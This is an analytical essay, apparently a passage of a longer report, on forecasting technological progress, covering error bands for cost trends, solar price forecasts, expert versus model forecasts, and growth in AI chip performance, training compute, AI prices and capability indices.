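Two-thirds of this variance comes from future shocks and one-third from uncertainty about the estimated drift. The two parts are equal at a horizon of 20 years, and the drift part is larger beyond that. A longer record reduces only the drift part.

Fitting a regression line to the same 21 yearly costs, and treating the deviations from it as independent, gives a much narrower band than the random walk does. The next table compares the two bands, using the same central forecast for both. It also includes a random walk with correlated shocks, which Farmer and Lafond introduced because the simple version underestimated forecast errors.

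| Method | Range after 10 years (central forecast 37%) | Range after 20 years (central forecast 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression line, independent errors | 29–46% | 10–18% |
| Random walk, independent shocks | 21–66% | 5–35% |
| Random walk, correlated shocks | 17–80% | 4–49% |

The regression band is narrow because the method assumes that one year's deviation from the trend does not carry over to the next. If costs follow the random walk with independent shocks, the ten-year band in the first row will contain the actual cost only about a quarter of the time, rather than the roughly two-thirds expected of a one-standard-deviation band.

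### Testing the error formula

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They estimated each drift from only five yearly changes. So short a window would be a poor choice for a real forecast, but it allowed them to make as many test forecasts as possible. This gave 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

Errors for different technologies are not directly comparable because some costs fluctuate more than others. The yearly change in cost has a standard deviation of 0.24 for transistors and 0.05 for Japanese beer. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility. They then averaged the squares of these normalized errors at each horizon and compared the result with the formula, adjusted for uncertainty in the volatility estimates.

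The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that continue into the following year. They replaced the independent shock n(t) with

v(t) + θ·v(t−1),

so that a shock of size v adds v to the logarithm of cost this year and another θ·v next year. For long horizons and long records, this multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63, the value they adopted, the factor is 1.9.

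That value of θ is less secure than the formula, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they instead estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the estimates, they got about 0.25, which statistical tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. The higher value may therefore be compensating for something else the model omits, such as changes in the drift. Still, adjusting this one number was enough to match the errors at 20 different horizons, which is some reassurance.

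Farmer and Lafond next tested whether all the errors follow one distribution. They divided each normalized error by the model's standard deviation for that forecast horizon. If the model is right, the scaled errors of a two-year forecast for beer and a 15-year forecast for transistors should come from the same bell-shaped curve, with somewhat heavy tails because the volatility is estimated from so few changes. The errors roughly followed this curve. In simulations of the model with θ = 0.63, 16% to 21% of random data sets deviated from the curve more than the real data did, so the real deviations are consistent with chance.

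A single 20-year record contains only two separate ten-year periods, far too few to check a ten-year error band. But if forecast errors in every technology follow the same rule once they are scaled by volatility, a forecaster can check that rule using the records of all the technologies together.

The pooled evidence at long horizons is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Judging by the series lengths Farmer and Lafond list, only nine of the 53 series are long enough for a 20-year hindcast. One of these, American milk production, has 79 yearly values and supplies a fifth of all the forecasts and almost half of those for 20 years ahead. Milk production improved by a steady 2% a year, so it offers little evidence about fast-moving technologies. Farmer and Lafond found qualitatively the same results when they gave every technology equal weight, but equal weighting can't make up for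 the small number of long records.

The selection of technologies is a bigger concern. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond excluded include crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity. In their data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 13% a year. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known that it would belong in the excluded group. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and forecasts for a new technology should have wider error bands.

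Even among the selected technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at longer horizons. This bias was not statistically significant for horizons up to 11 years, and the evidence for it beyond that was limited.

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, volatility (K) rose with the rate of improvement, roughly as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost). By this rule, volatility is about 0.10 for a technology improving at 10% a year and about 0.32 for one improving at 40%. With 20 past changes and independent shocks, a ten-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 for the slower technology and 3.5 for the faster one. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship, but suggested that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return.

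### Wright's law against Moore's law

François Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and found Wright's law only slightly better. Wright's law should have a clear advantage in hindcasts, because it requires a figure for future production and researchers usually supply the actual one, which no real forecaster would know.

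They explained the near-tie by rewriting Wright's law as a random walk, in which each year's change in log cost is a constant times that year's growth in cumulative production, plus a shock. If X stands for the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²·(τ + (sum of future X)²/(sum of squared past X)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. If X is the same number r every year, the fraction becomes (τ·r)²/(m·r²), which is τ²/m, and the formula is identical to the one for Moore's law. This extends Sahal's relation, which links the two laws when there is no noise, to their forecast errors.

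Wright's law can do better only if the growth of cumulative production varied a lot in the past, so that the data show how cost responds when production speeds up or slows down. But adding up production over many years smooths out its ups and downs. An approximation derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that if production grows by 10% a year with a volatility of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2 points. In most records, cumulative production is therefore almost indistinguishable from a steady exponential.

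Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the price of solar modules (the panels without installation) fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, which grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.32 a year. If that growth continued, both laws would put the price after ten years at about 30% of its starting level. If growth slowed to 0.10 a year, Wright's law would put it at 68%, while Moore's law would still put it at about 30%. Hindcasts provide little evidence about which would be right, because production in the records rarely slowed for long.

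Production is also hard to forecast. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that if solar energy kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, but they warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. By 2026, solar's share was still far below 20%.

S-curves are a natural alternative, since the spread of a technology does have a limit. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tested an asymmetric S-curve on the adoption of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They combined each technology's own data with what the others had in common. Their central forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and with only 5% of the adoption complete. A simple S-curve fit would be much less accurate. In his doctoral thesis,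 *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard fits tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible.

However, the 120 technologies all completed their S-curves, so the test leaves out those that failed early. The uncertainty for any one technology also remains large. For solar power in 2050, the 90% range runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16, or four doublings. If cumulative production differed by the same factor, solar modules would be about 65% cheaper at the top of the range than at the bottom under Wright's law.

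The choice between the laws matters most for policy. If production causes costs to fall, a government can make a technology cheaper by subsidizing purchases, but if costs fall with time alone, it might do better to wait. Hindcasts can't settle why costs fall, because lower prices also increase sales. Production and cost could therefore be strongly related even if producers learned nothing from experience.

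### Solar forecasts and what happened

Farmer and Lafond applied their model to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 past yearly changes. With θ = 0.63, this gives a central forecast of about $0.41 in 2020 and $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. The one-standard-deviation band for 2030 runs from about $0.05 to $0.42. They estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

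The model also gives the odds that one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 but was not improving on average. Solar would have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years, the time its central forecast takes to fall by a factor of three. More volatility in the rival's cost would not change this even-chance date, but would make solar more likely to become cheaper earlier or later than that.

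Solar costs have since fallen faster than the central forecast. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the cost of complete solar systems fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. If module prices had fallen at that rate from 2013, they would have reached 32% of their starting level by 2020, below the central forecast of 50% but within its one-standard-deviation band of 28% to 89%. The comparison is rough because modules are only part of a system.

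The projections used in climate policy were much further off. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar system costs for 2010 to 2020 from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and climate together. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, to 77% of their 2010 level by 2020. None had costs falling by as much as 6% a year, which would have left them at 54%. Actual costs fell to about 20%. Extending the long-run decline in module prices, about 10% a year, would have given about 35%. The International Energy Agency's projections were also consistently too high, even in scenarios with strong climate policy and rapid innovation.

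Many of these models do use Wright's law, but with added restrictions, such as a floor below which the modeler assumes the cost will never fall, or a limit on how fast a technology can spread. Without such restrictions, a model that minimizes cost may project that solar panels will be built impossibly fast, because building more makes them cheaper. But modelers had little evidence for where to set the floors, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. Like performance ceilings fitted to early data, the floors were far too pessimistic about progress.

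The comparison is not entirely fair to the teams with integrated models. They intend their results as projections, not forecasts, although governments rely on them. They also had to predict production, and they underestimated it. Way and colleagues supplied the actual production figures when they used Wright's law to hindcast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that make hydrogen from water). Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% bands of those hindcasts. A fairer comparison uses a forecast for 2020 that was published in 2010 and based on a simple version of Wright's law. According to Way and colleagues, it was far more accurate than any official projection of the time.

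Solar prices rose in early 2021 because the cost of polysilicon, the material in most solar cells, soared, as Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* reported. Polysilicon prices later collapsed, and solar prices plunged. In a comparison of 40 studies described by pv magazine, a few had forecasts close to the actual price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the plunge. A random walk would not have predicted it either, but it treats such swings as normal because the record contains similar ones. The high volatility that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar came largely from a departure from the trend in the 2000s.

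Forecasters may also be cautious for social reasons. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will drop 80% in ten years, although the cost of solar systems had just fallen by almost exactly that much in that time. A fixed statistical rule doesn't face this pressure, but the experts' caution isn't always a mistake. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for decades.

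### Statistical models against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took experts' past estimates of the future costs of six energy technologies and used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from past dates. They then scored both against costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, despite their worse record.

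But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias in the opposite direction at long horizons, so there is no good case for always adjusting forecasts one way. The six technologies are also related and the comparison covers a single period, as Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, points out in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. A decade that was unusually good for clean energy would produce the same pattern in all six.

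Experts may still be useful when a technology is too new to have a record. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customized for each site, then used technologies with known histories to convert the ratings into likely rates of cost reduction. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that in tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but a wide range can overlap with actual costs without being very informative, and three technologies are a small test.

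For new technologies, the analyst must also decide what counts as experience. An electrolyzer plant, for example, includes the cell stack, supporting equipment and construction work, and comes in several competing designs. Cumulative production could cover one design or all of them, in one country or worldwide. *The structure of technological learning* finds that reasonable choices lead to substantially different cost projections even at the same learning rate. The error formulas treat this choice as fixed, so their error bands omit the uncertainty it adds.

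### Where the error bands may fail

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research and sets out an agenda for continuing it. The Oxford Martin School is now extending the work to the capabilities and spread of AI. Applying the published error bands to AI capabilities would require some caution, because they were derived from quite different technologies.

Most of the data are costs or prices of a standard unit. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals, and many of those records come from a book published in 1972. A ton of ethylene is the same product from year to year, but televisions change, and a cost series leaves out improvements in quality. Performance can also have a natural limit that cost does not. A test score can't exceed 100%, for example, so its forecast errors can't keep growing as the formula implies.

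Another limitation is that the model uses one value of θ for every technology. Most individual records are too short to estimate it reliably, and the separate estimates range from −1 to 1. Farmer and Lafond think the true value probably varies. If so, the bands may be about right on average but too narrow for some technologies and too wide for others.

The model's most serious limitation is that its drift never changes. A shock permanently changes the level of cost but not its rate of decline. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their records contain clear breaks in trend. The measured averages include the errors these breaks caused, so the bands allow for breaks as large and as common as those in the data. But the model cannot represent a technology that permanently stops improving.

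Growth in processor clock speeds dropped from about 40% a year to 2.5% after 2004. Suppose a forecaster in 2004 had applied the model with 15 past yearly changes, θ = 0.63 and the volatility typical of such rapid improvement. The standard deviation of the 20-year forecast would have been a factor of about 13, which seems very cautious. The central forecast would still have been too high by a factor of about 500. Under the model, the probability of that outcome was roughly 1%. An engineer who knew how quickly chips were heating up would have thought a sharp slowdown far more likely.

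The model's forecasts would also have adjusted slowly to the change. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved with more past data, as one would expect if drifts rarely change. The pattern held for up to 35 yearly changes, though only five technologies had records long enough for that test. A forecaster who followed this finding in 2014 and used all 25 years of clock speeds would still have predicted growth of about 23% a year. Using only the latest five years would have given a figure close to the true one, but so short a window would have made forecasts much less accurate for a technology whose drift had not changed.

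## AI chips, training compute and prices

Most data series on AI hardware are only a few years old, so analysts have little choice about which years to fit. The record for computing as a whole is much longer and includes a far larger break in trend than the one in clock speeds.

### Computing per dollar since the nineteenth century

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus compared manual calculation, mechanical calculators and electronic computers by how quickly each completes standard calculations and what those calculations cost. He linked older tests to newer ones through machines covered by both. By this method, computing has improved since the days of manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Over 150 years, the gap between those factors amounts to only the difference between 21% and 24% annual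 growth.

An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), gives average growth of 30–35% a year since 1900, but this average combines two very different periods. Computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, or about 2.3% a year. From 1940 to 2001 it improved by 55% a year, according to the 2001 version. Extending the earlier trend from 1940 to 2001 would have predicted a fourfold gain, but the actual gain was about 400-billion-fold.

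The usual measure of energy efficiency is the number of computations a machine can perform in an hour at full load, divided by the electricity it uses in that hour. This measure ignores the power that idle computers use. Over the whole period from the 1940s to 2009, it doubled about every 1.6 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. Since about 2000, the doubling time has been closer to 2.6 years, largely because manufacturers could no longer keep lowering the voltage.

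### Growth rates for AI chips

Epoch AI, a research organization that compiles data on AI, publishes most of the current figures. In the next table, the data on chip speed come from *Trends in machine learning hardware*, and the data on chip energy efficiency come from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The last three rows come from *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Brackets show confidence intervals where Epoch AI gives them.

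| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 32-bit arithmetic | 35% (31–39%) | 2.3 years (2.1–2.6) | 45 AI chips |
| Operations per joule, leading chips | 40% | 2 years | Up to October 2024 |
| Performance per dollar, all AI chips sold | 49% (36–66%) | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) | 2023–2025, by quarter |
| Total computing power of chips sold per quarter | 150% (2.5-fold) | 9 months | Since 2024 |
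| Cost of training a frontier model | 250% (3.5-fold) | 6.6 months | Not stated |
| Computation used to train a frontier language model | 400% (5-fold) | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |

Chips are improving at rates similar to those seen earlier in the history of computing. The much faster growth in the lower rows comes mainly from buying more chips.

The figure for performance per dollar deserves a closer look, because its trend is not very exponential. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold by the total amount buyers paid for them:

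performance per dollar = Σ(performance_i × units_i) / Σ(price_i × units_i),

where i runs over 24 types of chip. This average grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Individual chips hardly changed. Epoch AI assumes a fixed price for every chip except the H100, the main chip of the previous generation, so nearly all the measured progress comes from changes in what people bought.

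The fitted growth rate of 49% a year is also a little too high. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, or 40% a year. When a series is flat, jumps in the middle and flattens again, a least-squares line is steeper than a line drawn between the endpoints. The published interval of 36–66% comes from resampling the 12 quarters, which contain only one change of generation, so it is little help in predicting whether the next generation will bring a similar jump.

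A comparison over a longer period gives some support for the 49%. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so its performance per dollar is 37 times as high. That is also a gain of about 49% a year over nine years. But this compares only two chips, and another pair could give a different rate.

### How number formats and the choice of chips change the slope

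AI models tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so chip designers have moved to numbers with fewer bits. They have also added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Both changes speed up AI work more than other work.

The fastest chip in Epoch AI's older data set performed about 90 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Using its tensor cores, the H100 performs about 495 trillion in a 32-bit format and about 990 trillion in a 16-bit format. An analyst who started a series with ordinary 32-bit speeds and ended it with 16-bit tensor speeds would add a one-time elevenfold gain. Spread over six years, that gain equals growth of 49% a year, which is more than the underlying trend.

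The newer series partly corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each. The two tensor figures for the H100 then give the same performance, since 495 × 32 = 990 × 16. The correction does not remove the gain from tensor cores. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports growth of 36% a year in 16-bit performance, with further gains from tensor cores and special number formats. At 36% a year, performance would grow 16-fold in nine years, far less than the 200-fold difference between the P100 and the GB300. Another Epoch AI summary, which introduces its hardware database, puts growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year.

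The estimated rate of improvement also depends on which chips are included. In an older analysis of price-performance, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.30 years for 91 graphics chips in 16-bit arithmetic, but 2.95 years for the top chips. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 20-fold gain and the second a tenfold one. The same analysis lists "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, with a doubling time of 1.08 years, which would give a gain of more than 600-fold. However, Huang's law describes speed rather than price-performance, and a faster chip may also cost more.

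Chips available at the same time differ widely in performance per dollar. In the last quarter of 2024, Google's TPU v6e delivered 18 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip for the Chinese market. That gap equals about seven years of progress at 49% a year. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If more companies design their own chips, measured performance per dollar could rise for some years with little technical progress.

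Peak speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), compared two measures of the same chip sales. Total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, while an index of capacity for running AI agents, which includes memory and communication, grew 4.6-fold. The second figure is the better starting point for forecasting how many AI agents companies can run.

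### What makes training compute grow

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It can be written as

C = S × (p/c) × u × T,

where S is the amount spent on chips, p/c is peak performance per dollar, u is the share of peak performance that the run achieves, and T is the length of the run. Since these terms multiply, so do their growth factors.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold and u is constant, the product of spending and run length must grow 3.2-fold a year (4.5/1.4). With the current figures of 5 and 1.49, the factor is 3.4. The uncertainty in performance per dollar alone gives a range of 3.0 to 3.7.

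Epoch AI's separate figure for growth in training costs, 3.5-fold a year, falls in this range. If those costs are based on the chip-hours each run uses, as is usual, the figure combines growth in spending on chips with growth in run length. Separating the two requires another assumption. For example, if runs become 20% longer each year, spending on the chips for a run must grow 2.8-fold.

The close agreement is partly luck, because the series cover different years. To keep compute on its trend, spending and run length together had to contribute a factor of 4.7 a year when performance per dollar was growing at 6% a year, but only 2.5 once it was doubling each year. Training compute can therefore grow smoothly even when the growth rates of its components change greatly.

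Chip sales show how quickly the balance can shift. The next table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

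Most of the growth in 2024 came from spending, but in 2025 better chips contributed more. The last column alone does not show that growth in spending slowed sharply.

### The price of a given AI score

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the cost (0.53⁴) is left after a year, a roughly 13-fold drop.

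The price estimates use five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each benchmark, they track the price of the cheapest model that reached a chosen score at each date. The cost is measured per question, so it reflects both the price per token (a word or part of a word) and the length of the answer. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that one of the required scores was 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) dates the measured decline from 2023. The claim that prices have fallen at this rate for five years rests on coarser evidence.

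Roodman and Bye describe the fall as four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These ratios compare logarithmic rates, which are easier to interpret as the time a cost takes to halve. The halving times here are calculated from Roodman and Bye's ratios and the periods TechSpot gives.

| Technology | Period | AI's rate of decline relative to it | Time for cost to halve |
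|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a given score | Since 2023 | | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | More than two decades | 4 times | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 times | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 times | 4.9 years |
| Electricity | Century up to 1973 | 54 times | 15 years |

The comparison favors AI because it sets three years of a new technology against decades of older ones. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition removes it. The 13-fold average therefore depends on how many of the scores in the sample are new. A fairer comparison would match AI against the fastest three years of each older technology.

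Two models with the same score on a science test may also differ greatly at other work, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any year. And a price can fall because investors are covering a company's losses, in which case part of the decline could reverse.

### Why one benchmark can fall so much faster

In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. It fell from about 30 cents a question with a model OpenAI released on January 31, 2025, to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the model released that day was o3-mini.

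A single price change can account for a good part of such a fall. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, 2026 (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). If the figure of four hundredths of a cent includes that cut, the fall before the cut was only 145-fold.

The price of the cheapest adequate model is also a frontier series, so it moves in steps. In March 2025, Epoch AI published such a series, in dollars per million tokens, for a score of 87% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

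| Date | Cheapest model to reach the score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | $3.50 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

The price fell 83-fold in 15 months, or about 34-fold a year. If the series had ended the day before the last model appeared, the fall would have been only about threefold a year. Cheap models had been improving all along, but the series did not reflect this until one of them reached the required score of 87%. A slightly different required score could have moved the last price drop by months.

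Prices can also stay nearly flat for long periods. According to TechSpot, the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in mid-2026. Averaging over several benchmarks and scores smooths out these steps, but the average rate of decline still differs by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an even wider range, with estimates of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year for two sets of mathematics problems.

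### Sellers' prices and buyers' costs

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline across the whole market. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with 4,605 benchmark scores and estimated that prices at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about twofold. The results probably differ mainly because Zhu included all posted prices, while Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model at each score. Customers who switch as soon as a cheaper adequate model appears can see the prices they pay fall much faster than the market average.

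Zhu also applied the method that statistical agencies use for software, which follows the price of each product from month to month. By this measure, prices fell only 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%, because the method doesn't count the benefit when a better model launches at an old model's price. Nordhaus had found a similar problem in official computer prices, which fell much more slowly than prices based on performance.

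The constant-quality figure is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, equal to two-thirds of the original figure. This is possible because a price index depends on how far apart the models are in quality as well as on their order. For example, a new model that costs the same as an old one ranks above it whether it is slightly better or much better, but the implied price cut is small in the first case and large in the second.

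Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of each token fell. This is consistent with the 13-fold annual fall, which is measured at a fixed score. However, simply dividing a company's AI bill by 13 each year would not give a reliable forecast.

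### Known limits and rising costs

Some of these trends have limits that an analyst can calculate, and number formats are the simplest case. Each halving of the number of bits allows about twice as many operations per second, but a number needs at least one bit. A chip that already uses 4-bit numbers can therefore gain at most two more doublings this way, and possibly fewer, because models may not work well enough with so few bits.

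The length of a training run is limited too, because better chips arrive while the run is under way. Suppose a company wants to do the most training computation by a fixed date and must use the hardware it can afford when the run begins. If affordable computing power grows at rate g, a run of L years uses hardware exp(−gL) times as powerful as what the company could afford at the end. Total computation is proportional to L·exp(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. With fivefold growth a year, g is 1.61 and the best length is about seven and a half months. If budgets stopped growing and only performance per dollar improved, the best length would be 2.5 years. Companies can lengthen runs for a while, but doubling the length increases computation only as much as 5.2 months of growth at the present rate.

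Training compute also cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. It grows fivefold a year, while the total computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, somewhat faster than current sales. At the current growth rates of training compute and chip sales, the share of new chips that the largest run needs doubles every year. If that share were 1% now, it would reach 100% in under seven years.

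Training compute still has room for a few years of growth. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Supply does not rise this fast everywhere. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production in 2025, and *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply.

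Physics sets a minimum energy per operation, but current chips are far above it. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 250 million bits. Even if an operation had to erase 5,000 bits, energy efficiency could double about 15 more times, which would take 30 years at the current pace. Ordinary engineering problems will probably slow progress long before then, as they did with clock speeds.

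Electricity supply has no comparable ceiling, but expanding it takes money and time. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, the power a training run needs grows about 3.6-fold a year if its length stays the same. A run that used one gigawatt today, about the capacity of the largest AI data centers, would need about 160 gigawatts in four years, a third of average American electricity generation. Since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, current projects indicate fairly well how much capacity will be available in the near future. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, the capacity of the largest site will have grown only about 2.2-fold a year. To stay on the fivefold trend, developers would have to use more of each site, train across several sites or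 run for longer.

Spending growth is the factor most likely to slow. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled in the three years or so after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which is growth of about 60% a year. Training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, training costs that started at 1% of these companies' capital spending would reach 100% in about six years.

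Individual AI companies have increased their spending much faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. After three more years at that pace, Anthropic would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year, roughly a twelfth of the present US economy. Customers' payments can finance part of this, since the company also uses the chips to serve them, but it must pay for a training run before the new model earns anything.

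Epoch AI expects the growth in training compute and costs to continue through 2030, and its report *AI in 2030* treats more compute as the key to AI progress. Four more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 625. At the current rate, better chips would supply a factor of about five, so the remaining factor of about 130 would have to come from higher spending and longer runs. A run that costs $1 billion today would then cost $130 billion. That is physically possible, but investors would have to expect a large enough return to justify it, and if they lost confidence, the trend could end much sooner than any technical limit would end it.

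## How AI capability series are built and fitted

Unlike chip speed or price, the ability of an AI model has no natural unit. Researchers infer it from tests, and the scale they choose largely determines the shape of the resulting curve. Percentage scores level off at or below 100%, however fast the models improve. Two widely used series avoid this limit. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one open-ended scale. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

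### Why test scores flatten

On a test whose questions are all equally hard, the best model's odds of answering one correctly (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) might start at 1 to 16 and quadruple every year. The yearly scores would then be 6%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% fits these scores perfectly, although the models improve at the same rate throughout. If their improvement accelerated, the scores would still flatten, but sooner.

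Plotting the logarithm of the odds turns the scores back into a straight line, but this works badly for scores near 100%. On a test of 200 questions, a model that goes from 98% to 99% has answered two more questions correctly. Its log odds rise by 0.70, about as much as in going from 50% to 67%, which takes 34 more correct answers. A few mistakes in the answer key can therefore hide a large improvement or create the appearance of one. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem at low scores, because guessing among four options gives 25%.

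A single test therefore covers only a short stretch of progress, about four years in this example. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which lengthens the stretch but doesn't remove the limit. A longer record requires joining results from several tests.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI joins tests with item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark (a standard test) is

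1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The analyst finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

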